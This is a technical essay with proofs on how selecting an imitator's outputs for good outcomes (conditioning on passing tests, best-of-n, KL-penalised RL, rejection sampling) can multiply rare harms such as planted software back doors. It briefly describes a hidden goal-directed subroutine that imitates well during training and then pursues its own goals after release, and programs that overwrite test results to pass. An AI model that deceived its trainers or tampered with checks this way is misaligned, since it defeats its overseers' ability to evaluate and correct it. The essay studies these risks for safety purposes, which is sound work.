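# How selecting an imitator's outputs for good outcomes weakens its safety guarantees

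## What an imitator guarantees, and how outcomes get selected

In imitation learning, a machine learning system learns to act by copying recorded behaviour. The person or people it copies are the demonstrator, and the trained model is the imitator. Engineers have built driving software and robot controllers this way. The language models behind chatbots also start out as imitators, because they first learn to predict the next word in mostly human-written text.

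An imitator learns a whole distribution of behaviour. If a hundred programmers write code for the same task, they will produce many different programs, some common and some rare, and a good imitator produces each kind about as often as they do. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) describes the usual way to train a language model to do this, which is to minimise log-loss on pairs of prompts and completions. The loss is large when the model gave a low probability to what the demonstrator wrote, and the average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the demonstrator's frequencies.

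Imitation is appealing for safety because people almost never do certain terrible things, and a faithful imitator of people would almost never do them either. This guarantee weakens under outcome selection, which means choosing among the imitator's outputs by how well they turn out. Outcome selection is routine. Users ask for expert work, draw several answers and keep the best, or rerun the model until its code passes the tests.

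### The argument that imitators are safe

Cohen and Hutter (2025) apply the idea to human extinction in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, an article in *AI Magazine*. They observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few who did would accept extinction. An imitator that seized control and then let everyone die would therefore be easy to tell apart from any real person, whereas an advanced imitator should be good at imitating.

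Most of the article rebuts six arguments to the contrary. Several of these imagine a goal-directed subroutine that forms inside the imitator and takes control of its outputs. In one version, the subroutine lets the model imitate well throughout training so that training doesn't alter it, then pursues its own goals after release. Cohen and Hutter reply that the only useful thing such a subroutine could do during training is approve the output of whatever part does the imitating. A constant "yes" could do this just as well, so training should gradually remove the subroutine. They admit that this argument isn't conclusive. They are also optimistic only about imitators, and regard reinforcement learners (systems trained to collect as much reward as possible) that plan over the long term as a real extinction risk.

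A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that no human has taken total control because no human has been able to, which is no evidence that none would. This is a good objection, but it is partly answered by the fact that a faithful copy of a human inherits human inability along with human restraint. Cohen and Hutter make much the same point against another of the six arguments. They argue that a person writing a story about a superintelligence cannot include a working plan for world conquest, so an imitator of that person will not either. This answer depends on the imitator staying at human skill, and people usually select outputs to get more than that.

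### The guarantee in its plainest form

Let P be the base distribution, the distribution of the imitator's outputs before any selection. Let the base harm rate, δ, be the probability of some harmful event under P. A perfect imitator has the same distribution as the demonstrator, so every event, including the harmful one, has the same probability under both.

Suppose a programmer would plant a back door, a hidden way for an attacker to get into the software, in one of every million programs. An imitator of that programmer would do so at the same rate. The guarantee covers only the rate, so a company that independently generates a million programs still has a 63% chance of getting at least one back door. The guarantee also doesn't protect against things programmers do all the time, such as writing ordinary bugs.

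A real imitator has to learn the distribution from examples, and will get some of it wrong. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) proves a version of the guarantee that holds while the imitator is still learning, in a world that never resets after a mistake. Its algorithm weights many candidate models of the demonstrator by how well each has predicted so far. It gives each action the lowest probability that any leading candidate assigns to it, and uses the leftover probability to hand the choice to the real demonstrator, which happens less often as the candidates come to agree. The theorem assumes that the true demonstrator is among the candidates. Outside a small probability that the true model drops out of the leading group, it bounds the chance of any bad event by a given time. The bound shrinks towards zero as the event becomes rarer under the demonstrator,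 but extremely slowly, roughly with the cube of a logarithm. Even in an easy case with two possible actions, a single time step, an initial weight of one half on the true model and a cut-off of 0.01 for joining the leading group, the bound is below 1, and therefore informative, only when the demonstrator's own probability of the event is under about 10⁻²¹⁴. The theorem establishes that events rare under the demonstrator can also be rare under the learner, but it is far from guaranteeing that a one-in-a-million event stays that rare.

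### Measuring how far selection moves a distribution

Selection replaces P with a new distribution, Q. For example, suppose a program passes its tests 10% of the time under P and 50% under Q.

The density ratio of an output is its probability under Q divided by its probability under P. Here it is 0.5/0.1 = 5 for outputs that pass and 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 for outputs that fail. The harm rate after selection is exactly δ times the average density ratio of the harmful outputs, weighted by each output's share of the harm under P. The other measures summarize all the density ratios in one number.

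Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which equals the largest change in the probability of any event. In the example it is 0.4.

KL divergence is the logarithm of the density ratio, averaged over the outputs of Q. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and the example gives 0.5 × ln 5 + 0.5 × ln 0.56 ≈ 0.51 nats. Averaging over P instead would give a different quantity.

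Chi-squared divergence is the variance of the density ratio under P. The ratio's mean under P is always 1, so the divergence here is 0.1 × (5 − 1)² + 0.9 × (0.56 − 1)² ≈ 1.78.

These measures diverge when selection makes a rare outcome more likely. Suppose the two outcomes are "back door" and "no back door", and selection raises the probability of a back door from one in a million to one in a hundred.

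| Measure | Passing rises from 10% to 50% | Back doors rise from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Density ratio of the rising outcome | 5 | 10,000 |
| Total variation | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0.51 | 0.08 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 1.78 | 100 |

The second change is trivial in total variation but enormous in chi-squared. Russo (2026) explains in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that chi-squared heavily penalises giving weight to actions that were rare before, but penalises dropping common actions only lightly. KL lies in between, and is small here because only 1% of the outputs are involved, though raising back doors to 50% would require a KL divergence of about 6.2 nats.

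*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes leading language models as reinforcement learners that a KL penalty keeps close to a purely predictive base model. A tight enough KL limit ensures that outcomes very unlikely under the base model stay unlikely, and any finite limit ensures that impossible ones stay impossible. A limit on total variation is a much worse safeguard. The paper proves that under such a limit, only reward-maximizing actions gain probability, even when the base policy is entirely trustworthy. If the reward is flawed, those may be the actions to avoid.

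### Selecting the programmer's work

Suppose the company gives its imitator a task so hard that only one program in a hundred passes the tests. The acceptance probability p, the chance under P that an output meets the criterion, is then 0.01. The back door still has a base rate of one in a million.

Conditioning on success means dropping the failing programs and keeping the passing ones in their original proportions. Every passing program becomes 1/p = 100 times as likely, and every failing one gets probability zero. Back doors become more common, by a factor of at most 1/p, if programs that contain them pass the tests more often than other programs do, and less common if they pass less often.

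The company can do this by generating a program, testing it, discarding it if it fails, and starting afresh until one passes. The chance that the first pass comes on attempt k and is a particular program x is (1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ × P(x). Summed over all k, this gives P(x)/p, which is exactly the conditional probability of x given a pass. Retrying until the tests pass is therefore the same as conditioning on success, provided that each attempt is a fresh draw from the same distribution. This still holds if the company limits the number of attempts. With a limit of 50, it gets no passing program about 60% of the time, but the programs it does get follow the same distribution. Pasting the error message into the next prompt breaks the equality, because the second attempt then comes from a different distribution than the first. The company also has to run the failing programs to test them. Each success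 takes a hundred attempts on average, and a program can do damage during a test that it goes on to fail.

Best-of-n sampling, in which the company draws n programs and keeps the one with the highest score, differs slightly from conditioning on a score above a fixed threshold, because a program only has to beat the other n − 1 draws. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives its exact distribution. When no two outputs tie, the probability of choosing an output is Fⁿ − Gⁿ, where F is the chance that a single draw scores no higher than that output and G is the chance that it scores strictly lower. If the score is speed and n is 100, a program at the 95th percentile will sometimes be the fastest in its batch, and it ends up about 0.6 times as common as it was under P. Conditioning on the fastest 1% would have eliminated it. If the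 score is only pass or fail and 1% of programs pass, a batch of 100 contains no passing program 37% of the time, and best-of-n then returns a failure.

A company may train the model on the programs that pass, so that it no longer has to discard ninety-nine in a hundred. In *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (2026), Russo calls this success conditioning and treats it as an update that a developer can repeat. Russo finds the same structure in STaR, which fine-tunes a language model on its own reasoning when that reasoning led to a correct answer, in part of the training of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and in the common practice of fine-tuning on highly rated answers. The ideal update gives each next word the probability it had under the old model, given the text so far and given that the finished program passes. A model that followed this rule perfectly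 would reproduce the old model's distribution over whole programs, conditional on passing.

Actual fine-tuning only approximates it, and the approximation is weakest for rare harms, where safety depends on it most. A million samples from the programmer's imitator yield about 10,000 passing programs to train on. The million samples contain one back door on average, and it may not be among the 10,000. The trained model's back-door rate therefore depends largely on how the model generalises from data with one back door or none.

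Prompting for brilliance is the loosest of these practices. Somebody types a comment at the top of the file stating that the world's best programmer wrote what follows, and nobody tests the result. The model continues with the sort of code that tends to follow such comments in its training text, where some of the commenters were excellent programmers and others were boasting. The prompt conditions the model on a piece of text rather than on success, and the two are linked only as strongly as they were in the training data.

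Decision Transformers come closer to selecting for actual outcomes. These sequence models learn from episodes labelled with the total reward each one earned, so a user can ask for behaviour that goes with a high total. The label is a measurement, unlike the comment in the file, which was only a claim. Even so, some of the episodes that did well were lucky, and, as Russo notes, a model can imitate the actions in them without being able to re-create the luck. For example, if the programmer's test suite randomly fails good code half of the time, asking for a program that passed will not change that failure rate.

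## Proofs: conditioning on an event of probability p

Conditioning on success is the easiest kind of outcome selection to analyse, because it treats all successful outputs alike. Let E be the set of programs that pass the company's tests, and let p be the probability of E under P. Conditioning gives a density ratio of 1/p in E and 0 outside it, and the other measures follow from this ratio.

Every output of the new distribution lies in E and so has the same density ratio. The KL divergence is therefore exactly ln(1/p).

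Under P, the ratio is 1/p with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p, so its variance, the chi-squared divergence, is

p × (1/p − 1)² + (1 − p) × (0 − 1)² = 1/p − 1.

Total variation is 1 − p, because the probability of E rises from p to 1 and no event changes by more than that.

If one program in a hundred passes, these come to 4.6 nats, 99 and 0.99. The chi-squared figure also equals the relative improvement in the company's success rate, which rises from p to 1, a gain of (1 − p)/p, or 1/p − 1. This is a special case of Russo's proof that, for each decision in a sequence, the relative improvement from success conditioning equals the chi-squared divergence it causes. The special case treats the whole program as one decision and assumes that the program alone determines whether the tests pass.

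### The effect on the harm rate

Let H be the set of harmful outputs, which has probability δ under P. Conditioning on E keeps only the part of H inside E and multiplies its probability by 1/p. That part cannot be more probable than H, so the new harm rate is at most δ/p. If δ is one in a million and p is 0.01, the probability that a delivered program has a back door is at most 1 in 10,000.

The exact rate depends on how often harmful outputs succeed. Let s be the probability that an output meets the criterion given that it is harmful. The harm rate after conditioning is then

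δ × s/p.

This is greater than δ only if s is greater than p. The bound is tight when every harmful output meets the criterion (s = 1).

Back doors could plausibly come close to this worst case. Ordinary tests check whether the software works, and somebody able to hide a back door can probably also write working code. If 80% of back-doored programs pass, compared with 1% of all programs, back doors are 80 times as common among the programs that pass. The rate of harm increases even more when the harm itself makes a program pass. If one program in 100,000 overwrites the test results so that they always show a pass, all of these programs survive, and they make up one in 1,000 of the programs the company keeps.

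Conditioning can also make the harm less likely. If the back door needs a network connection and the tests fail any program that opens one, s is 0 and conditioning removes the back doors. If one back-doored program in 1,000 passes, the rate of back doors falls tenfold, to one in ten million.

The bound is vacuous once p is as small as δ. When only one program in a million passes, all of those that pass could be back-doored, and base rates alone can't rule this out. The bound can matter at much larger values of p, because even small rates are important when there are many users. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, point out that a deployed language model may answer billions of queries. Over a billion queries, a harm rate of one in a million means about 1,000 harmful answers, and selection at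 p = 0.01 could raise that to 100,000. Both numbers use the imitator's own δ, which may differ from the demonstrator's if the imitator is imperfect.

### Why there is no cheaper way to guarantee success

The company could make sure that every program passes in other ways, such as always delivering the same passing program or favouring shorter ones. None of these changes the distribution less than conditioning does, as measured by KL divergence.

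The proof uses the fact that sorting outputs into groups and keeping only each group's total probability never increases KL divergence (the data processing inequality). If a group has total probability a under Q and b under P, its outputs contribute a × ln(a/b) to the KL divergence, plus a times the KL divergence between the two distributions inside the group. The second term is never negative, so dropping it never increases the total.

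Let Q be any distribution that puts all its probability on E, and sort the programs into those that pass and those that fail. The passing group has probability 1 under Q and p under P. The failing group has probability 0 under Q, so it contributes nothing to the divergence. The divergence between the grouped distributions is therefore 1 × ln(1/p), and the full divergence is at least as large. Conditioning P on E gives a divergence of exactly ln(1/p), so no such Q has a smaller divergence from P.

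This result also appears outside AI safety. Kumar and Ré (2011), in *Probabilistic Management of OCR Data using an RDBMS*, proved it for a database of scanned text. Software that reads scans is often unsure what a line says, and their database kept only some of the possible readings. They showed that the probabilities of the kept readings should stay in their original proportions.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) also show in *RL's Razor* that, for any Q inside E, the KL divergence of Q from P is ln(1/p) plus the KL divergence of Q from the conditional distribution. The second term is zero only if Q is the conditional distribution, so only conditioning minimizes the divergence from P. For example, suppose that the company always delivers one particular passing program, which had a probability of one in 10,000 under P. If that program has a back door, every customer gets it. The divergence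 is ln(10,000), or 9.2 nats, which is twice the divergence under conditioning, and the program's density ratio is 10,000 instead of 100.

A company could also settle for a higher pass rate that is still below 100%. Smith, Diamant and Trippe (2025), in *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints*, look for the distribution closest in KL to a base model that produces some class of output at a chosen rate. The solution is an exponential tilt, which in this case means multiplying all the outputs in the class by one constant and all the others by another. To raise the pass rate from p to t, the constants are t/p and (1 − t)/(1 − p), and the cost is

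t × ln(t/p) + (1 − t) × ln((1 − t)/(1 − p)).

Raising the share of passing programs from 1% to 50% takes 1.6 nats of KL divergence, about a third of what raising it to 100% takes. The bound on harm at 50% is half the bound at 100%, because passing programs become 50 times as likely instead of 100 times.

### Reinforcement learning towards the same target

Developers often train reasoning models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic checker gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. Many add a penalty of β times the KL divergence from the base model. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) shows that as β shrinks towards zero, the optimal policy under this penalty approaches the base model conditioned on being correct. The optimal policy multiplies the base model's probability of each correct answer by e^(1/β), then rescales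 all probabilities to sum to 1. If 1% of the base model's answers are correct and β is 0.1, correct answers become 99.6 times as likely, compared with 100 times under exact conditioning. For every positive β the density ratio stays below 1/p, so the harm bound of δ/p holds.

The 1/p bound no longer has to hold when the penalty weight β is exactly zero, as it is in some training runs. Every distribution over correct answers then earns full reward, including one made up entirely of back-doored programs that pass. Even with a penalty, training may not reach the best policy. Kruszewski and colleagues argue that training tends to concentrate probability on a few correct answers, because its objective barely penalises leaving the others out. If so, the favoured answers can end up with density ratios far above 1/p.

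Shenfeld and colleagues prove a more encouraging result: under idealised assumptions, reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward converges to the successful policy closest in KL to the starting model, even without a KL penalty. They also trained a small language model, Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, on maths, science questions and tool use. Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty kept the model closer to its starting point than supervised training on given answers did, and reduced its performance on unrelated benchmarks less.

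These findings are compatible because a model can stay closer to the base model than supervised training would leave it and still fall well short of matching the conditional distribution. Shenfeld and colleagues note that neural networks do not generally satisfy the assumptions of their proof. They also measured lost skills, and that loss could stay small while a rare harm became much more common. A model trained this way may therefore not obey the δ/p bound, even though its ideal target does.

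### Density ratio and KL as limits on harm

Conditioning on an event of probability p = 0.01 gives a largest density ratio of 100 and a KL divergence of 4.6 nats, but the bound on the ratio is a much stronger safety guarantee. If no ratio exceeds 100, a harm that had a one-in-a-million probability before conditioning has a probability of at most one in 10,000 afterward. A KL bound of 4.6 nats alone would allow that probability to reach 38%.

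To find how high the harm rate can go, sort the outputs into harmful and harmless and apply the data processing inequality again. If the harm rate after selection is h, then

KL ≥ h × ln(h/δ) + (1 − h) × ln((1 − h)/(1 − δ)).

With δ at one in a million and h at 0.38, the first term is about 4.9 and the second about −0.3, for a total of 4.6. The exponential tilt, now applied to harm, meets this limit exactly. It raises the share of back-doored programs to 38% and scales all the others down in proportion. Selection of this kind would be perverse, but a limit on KL alone does not exclude it.

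The table gives the highest possible harm rate under each kind of limit when δ is one in a million. Each limit equals the value that conditioning produces.

| Acceptance probability p | Density ratio at most 1/p | Chi-squared at most 1/p − 1 | KL at most ln(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.000002 | 0.001 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 0.00001 | 0.003 | 0.20 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.38 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.55 |

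Even conditioning on a coin flip uses enough KL to permit a harm rate of 7%.

The gap widens as the harm gets rarer. Russo proves that under a fixed KL limit, the probability of an action with base probability δ can rise to a level that shrinks only as 1/ln(1/δ), while under a fixed chi-squared limit the level shrinks as √δ. With a cap on the density ratio, it shrinks in proportion to δ. If the programmer becomes a thousand times more trustworthy and plants a back door in only one program per billion, the density-ratio bound at p = 0.01 falls a thousandfold, to one in ten million. The chi-squared bound falls from 1% to 0.03%. The KL bound falls only from 38% to 25%, so most of the benefit of the programmer's greater trustworthiness is lost.

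A KL limit must be extremely tight to give strong protection. Guaranteeing a back-door rate below one in 10,000 this way requires a limit of about 0.0004 nats. Conditioning at p = 0.01 uses nearly 13,000 times that much, so a company with such a limit could hardly select for anything.

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, faced the same problem in a different setting. To limit how often a model reproduces a copyrighted work, they compared the model with a "safe" model that had never seen the work. If no output is more than 2ᵏ times as likely under the model as under the safe one, the same bound holds for every event, including producing a near copy. The proof sums the probabilities of the outputs in the event. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025), which revisits this definition and discusses its limitations, uses only the version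 that caps the largest ratio.

Vyas and colleagues also prove a bound from KL, but it requires the log of the density ratio to stay near its average for almost all of the model's outputs. The bound adds a term for the probability that it doesn't. Conditioning satisfies this assumption because every output it produces has a log-ratio of ln(1/p), so the added term is zero and the bound becomes δ/p. In the distribution with 38% back doors, the log-ratio is about 12.9 for the back-doored programs and −0.5 for the rest. The average is still 4.6, but almost no output has a log-ratio near that.

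The δ/p guarantee holds because conditioning multiplies the probability of every outcome in E by the same factor, 1/p, which can't be inferred from the KL divergence alone. To rely on the guarantee, one must know that the selection was conditioning or have another upper bound on the density ratio. Best-of-n sampling, for instance, needs its own calculation.

### Several conditions in a row

Companies usually apply more than one check. Suppose that 1% of programs pass the tests, 10% of those run fast enough, and a reviewer likes half of what remains. A program meets all three conditions with probability 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0005. Taking logs turns the product into a sum, so the total KL divergence is 4.6 + 2.3 + 0.7 = 7.6 nats. Together, the checks can make a harmful output up to 1/0.0005 = 2,000 times more likely, so a one-in-a-million back door could appear in as many as one delivered program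 in 500.

Each probability in the product must be conditional on passing the earlier checks. If a second test suite passes everything that passed the first, it adds nothing to ln(1/p). When conditions conflict, ln(1/p) is larger than the sum of their separate values. Suppose one program in ten is fast and one in ten is easy to read, but only one in 1,000 is both, because the tricks that make code fast also make it obscure. Requiring both gives 6.9 nats, compared with 4.6 if the two were independent.

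Many mild checks can therefore weaken the guarantee as much as one severe check. Twenty checks that each reject half of the remaining programs leave about one in 1,050,000, so the bound on a one-in-a-million harm becomes vacuous. The harm may still be unlikely. Each check multiplies the harm rate by its own s/p, where s and p are now the pass rates of harmful programs and of all programs, counting only those that passed the earlier checks. The worst case requires back-doored programs to pass all twenty checks with certainty. A check that back-doored programs fail more often than others lowers the harm rate, and the company can add one deliberately.

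### The cost of screening out a harm

Screening out harmful outputs also conditions on an event, that the output is not harmful. This event has probability 1 − δ, so the KL divergence of the screened distribution from the original is ln(1/(1 − δ)), which is approximately δ when δ is small. For the programmer, removing every back door gives a divergence of about a millionth of a nat, while conditioning on a back door being present gives ln(1/δ), or 13.8 nats.

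The screen still adds little to the KL divergence if the company applies it after the tests. At p = 0.01, at most one passing program in 10,000 has a back door, so removing them all adds at most 0.0001 nats. The other passing programs keep their relative proportions. A KL limit is also poor at detecting rare harms, because the total is almost the same with or without the back doors.

Real screens make mistakes. Suppose a screen catches 99% of the back doors among the passing programs but also rejects 1% of the sound ones. The penalty for using it is about 0.01 nats, nearly all of it from rejecting sound programs. In the worst case at p = 0.01, the screen lowers the back-door rate from one in 10,000 back to about one in a million, which reverses the increase caused by selecting on the tests. This requires the screen to catch 99% of the back doors that pass the tests, which may be better hidden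 than the ones the company used to evaluate it.

A screen adds little divergence only if it can recognise the harm, and learning to recognise something that turns up once in a million programs is hard. Zhao and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in reinforcement learning, which directly lowers the probability of a bad output only when the model produces it. As the model improves, it produces fewer bad outputs, so training has fewer chances to correct them. Their method trains a second model to find low-reward outputs, then reduces the probability of those outputs in the main model. One version of the second model's target is the main model conditioned on a reward below some threshold, which is outcome selection deliberately aimed at harm. In limited tests, this did worse than a softer version that shifts probability towards low-reward outputs, possibly because a threshold gives no signal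 when none of the samples fall below it.

The search makes rare failures easier to find, but only if the reward model gives them low scores. If the reward model scores a back-doored program as highly as a sound one, nothing steers the search toward it.

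## Proofs: picking the best of n samples

Unlike conditioning, best-of-n sampling makes some surviving programs much more likely and others only slightly more likely, but no program becomes more than n times as likely as it was under P.

### Why the harm rate rises at most n times

Best-of-n can only return a program that it drew. If one program in a million has a back door and the company draws 100, the batch contains a back door with probability 1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰, just under one in 10,000. In general, the harm rate after selection is at most

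1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ,

which is below nδ whenever n is more than 1. The same reasoning applies to any individual program, so n is also a cap on the density ratio.

The cap holds however the company chooses from the batch. An engineer could pick a favourite, or the company could pick at random but favour high scores, a softened version of best-of-n that Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) analyse in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*. The bound of nδ holds even if the draws aren't independent, provided that each one on its own follows P. But n has to count every program that competed, including any that a tool discards without showing the company.

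The exact distribution shows which programs come close to the cap. Without ties, best-of-n returns a program with probability Fⁿ − Gⁿ, where F and G are again the chances that a single draw scores no higher than it and strictly lower than it. This is the chance that all n draws score no higher, minus the chance that all of them score strictly lower. The program's probability under P is F − G, so its density ratio is

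(Fⁿ − Gⁿ)/(F − G) = Fⁿ⁻¹ + Fⁿ⁻²G + … + Gⁿ⁻¹.

The sum has n terms, none greater than 1. *BOND* (2024) derives the same sum for scores that can tie, with the earliest of the tied draws winning.

When each individual program is very rare, F and G are almost equal and the ratio is close to nFⁿ⁻¹, the expression in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026). With n = 100, the very best programs become nearly 100 times as likely, and those of median quality almost disappear. Only programs above about the 95.5th percentile become more likely. Back doors spread evenly through the whole ranking would stay as common as before. They would become ten times as common if they were spread evenly through only the top 10%, and 63 times as common if they were spread evenly through only the top 1%.

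The worst case is a harmful output that scores higher than every other output. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) gives an example with two outputs, a common safe one and a rare unsafe one that passes a faulty safety check and scores higher. Best-of-n returns the unsafe output whenever it appears among the n samples, so the bound of 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ is exact. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) gives the same expression, with p in place of δ, for the chance that best-of-n finds a correct answer. Best-of-n is useful because it finds rare outputs that score well, and some of those may be harmful.

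### The KL formula and its correction

To calculate the KL divergence, we can arrange all possible programs along a line from 0 to 1, from lowest score to highest, and give each a segment as long as its probability under P. Drawing a program from P is then the same as picking a uniformly random point on the line and taking the program whose segment contains it. Best-of-n picks n such points and keeps the rightmost.

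The rightmost point lies below u with probability uⁿ, so its density at u is nuⁿ⁻¹, compared with 1 for a single random point. The KL divergence between them is the average of ln(nuⁿ⁻¹) over rightmost points. The average of ln u is −1/n, which gives

ln n − (n − 1)/n.

For years, researchers used this formula as the exact KL divergence of best-of-n. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) lists values from 1.2 nats for n = 8 to 5.2 for n = 512. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023) gives 3.17 nats for best-of-64, alongside divergences measured by sampling for other models. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* does state the condition that no single output has a positive probability (the distribution has no point masses). A language model can't meet this condition exactly, because it writes discrete text.

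Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is only an upper bound. It gives the KL divergence between the distributions of points on the line, but the company receives programs, from which it can tell only which segment each point fell in. Replacing points with segments groups the points together, and grouping never increases KL divergence. Their proof, which assumes finitely many outputs and no ties, adds up the divergence lost in each segment.

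The paper's simplest example is a model that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, where 1 gets the higher score. Best-of-n returns 0 only if all n draws are 0, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. As n grows, the model outputs 1 almost every time, and the KL divergence approaches ln 2, about 0.69 nats, from below. The formula, however, grows without limit, giving 1.40 nats at n = 10 and 5.91 at n = 1,000. The density ratio never exceeds 2, because an output that starts at probability 1/2 can at most double in probability.

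The formula is accurate when a batch is unlikely to contain the same output twice. Beirami and colleagues show that it overshoots by at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability that two independent draws are identical. If that probability is one in a million, the error at n = 100 is at most 0.02 nats. The probability is easily that low for long programs, but it may be higher for short answers. When Beirami and colleagues tested the language model Gemma 9B on prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already loose at n of about 20. The error grows without limit once n is much larger than 1/P(x), where x is the highest-scoring output.

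Correcting the formula gives a smaller divergence from the base model, but that doesn't necessarily mean best-of-n is safer. In another example from Beirami and colleagues, the highest-scoring of five possible outputs has a base probability of one in 10,000, and the other four share the rest equally. At n = 100 the true KL divergence is about 1.41 nats, far below the formula's 3.62, and nearly all of it comes from favouring the second-best output. But the highest-scoring output is 99.5 times as likely as under the base model, and it contributes less than 0.05 nats to the total, even if it is the harmful one. Beirami and colleagues also propose using the winning output's base probability to estimate the divergence, but they warn that the estimate can vary widely in cases like this, depending on whether the rare output turns up.

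### Win rates, and conditioning on the top 1/n

The win rate is the probability that a selected output scores higher than a fresh draw from P, with ties counting as half a win. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) favour it over average reward because developers usually train scoring models on pairwise comparisons, which makes the size of a score hard to interpret.

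Beirami and colleagues prove that the win rate of best-of-n is at most n/(n + 1). Best-of-n picks from n programs, and its opponent is one more program drawn the same way. Without ties, each of the n + 1 programs is equally likely to be the best, so the opponent wins with probability 1/(n + 1). Ties reduce the win rate of best-of-n. In the coin example it never exceeds 75%, because the opponent also comes up 1 half the time.

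An alternative to best-of-n is to condition on the output's score being in the top 1/n. This event has probability p = 1/n, so the KL divergence is ln n. The largest density ratio is n, as it is for best-of-n. The table assumes that ties are negligible.

| n | KL of best-of-n, at most (nats) | KL of conditioning on the top 1/n (nats) | Largest harm multiplier, both methods | Win rate of best-of-n, at most |
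|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 2.30 | 10 | 90.9% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 4.61 | 100 | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 6.91 | 1,000 | 99.9% |

Going from 100 samples to 1,000 adds less than one percentage point to the win rate but makes the worst-case harm ten times as likely. The gain in win rate may understate the benefit, since it doesn't measure how much better the winner is.

Best-of-n has a KL divergence almost one nat lower than conditioning on the top 1/n, because it returns something from further down when none of its draws is in the top 1/n. Beirami and colleagues find that best-of-n gets a better win rate for a given KL divergence than conditioning on a threshold does. Conditioning does better when the limit is on the density ratio. With a cap of 100, conditioning on the top 1% wins 99.5% of the time, compared with 99.0% for best-of-100. No other distribution under that cap can do better,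 because conditioning already gives the top programs as much probability as the cap allows. To match the 3.62 nats of best-of-100, a company could condition on the top 2.7%, which would win 98.7% of the time and make harm at most 37 times as likely, rather than at most 100 times. For a company worried about rare harms, that reduction looks worth losing about a third of a percentage point in win rate.

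The cap also distinguishes best-of-n from other methods with the same KL divergence. OpenAI notes that reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarisation typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective started to fall, and that best-of-n would need around 60,000 samples to reach 10 nats. With that many samples, a one-in-a-million harm could reach a rate of at most 6%, whereas a 10-nat limit alone would allow 76%.

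### Other measures of divergence

*Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves the KL bound with an argument that also works for many other divergences. The proof writes the score of a random output as a non-decreasing function of an exponentially distributed random number. The highest of n scores is then the same function of the largest of n such numbers. Any divergence that grouping outcomes cannot increase is therefore at most as large between best-of-n and a single sample as it is between the largest number and a single one. The bound still holds when outputs share a score, as long as best-of-n does not favour some tied outputs over others. The KL formula is exact when each output has its own score and the scores vary continuously.

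The next table evaluates Mroueh's bounds at n = 100 and compares them with conditioning on the top 1%.

| Measure | Bound for best-of-n | At n = 100 | Top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | ln n − (n − 1)/n | 3.62 | 4.61 |
| Chi-squared | (n − 1)²/(2n − 1) | 49.3 | 99 |
| Total variation | (1 − 1/n) × n^(−1/(n − 1)) | 0.945 | 0.99 |
| Hellinger | 2(√n − 1)²/(n + 1) | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| KL with P and Q swapped | n − 1 − ln n | 94.4 | infinite |
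| Rényi, order 2 | ln(n²/(2n − 1)) | 3.92 | 4.61 |

The Hellinger measure averages the squared difference between 1 and the square root of the density ratio. The KL divergence with P and Q swapped heavily penalises making common outputs rare. It is infinite for conditioning, because conditioning removes every output below the threshold.

Rényi divergence is a family of measures that give more weight to large density ratios as their order, α, rises. The bound for best-of-n is

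ln(n^α/(α(n − 1) + 1))/(α − 1).

This bound approaches the KL bound as α approaches 1, and ln n, the logarithm of the largest possible ratio, as α goes to infinity. At n = 100 it is 3.62 at order 1, 3.92 at order 2 and 4.35 at order 10, and it approaches 4.61 as the order increases. Conditioning on the top 1% gives 4.61 at every order, because all the outputs it keeps have the same ratio.

As with conditioning, the choice of measure matters greatly for rare harms. Suppose a back door has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in a single sample. At n = 100, its chance of appearing in the selected output is at most 31% by the KL bound alone, 0.7% by the chi-squared bound, and 0.01% by the cap on the density ratio.

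### Rejection sampling

The term "rejection sampling" can be confusing because many papers use it for best-of-n, as *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out. The classical method draws outputs from P one at a time until it accepts one, rather than drawing a fixed batch. It requires a target distribution Q whose density ratio to P never exceeds some number M, and it accepts each output with probability equal to that output's density ratio divided by M. Accepted outputs follow Q exactly, and each takes M draws on average.

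Retrying until the tests pass is a special case, in which the target is P conditioned on passing and M is 1/p. The method then accepts every program that passes and rejects the rest. The expected number of draws, 1/p, is also the largest factor by which harm can increase. A company that doesn't know p can still estimate the KL divergence, ln(1/p), from its retry counts. If the first success comes on attempt k, the company computes 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(k − 1), or zero when k is 1. Beirami and colleagues prove that this sum equals ln(1/p) on average.

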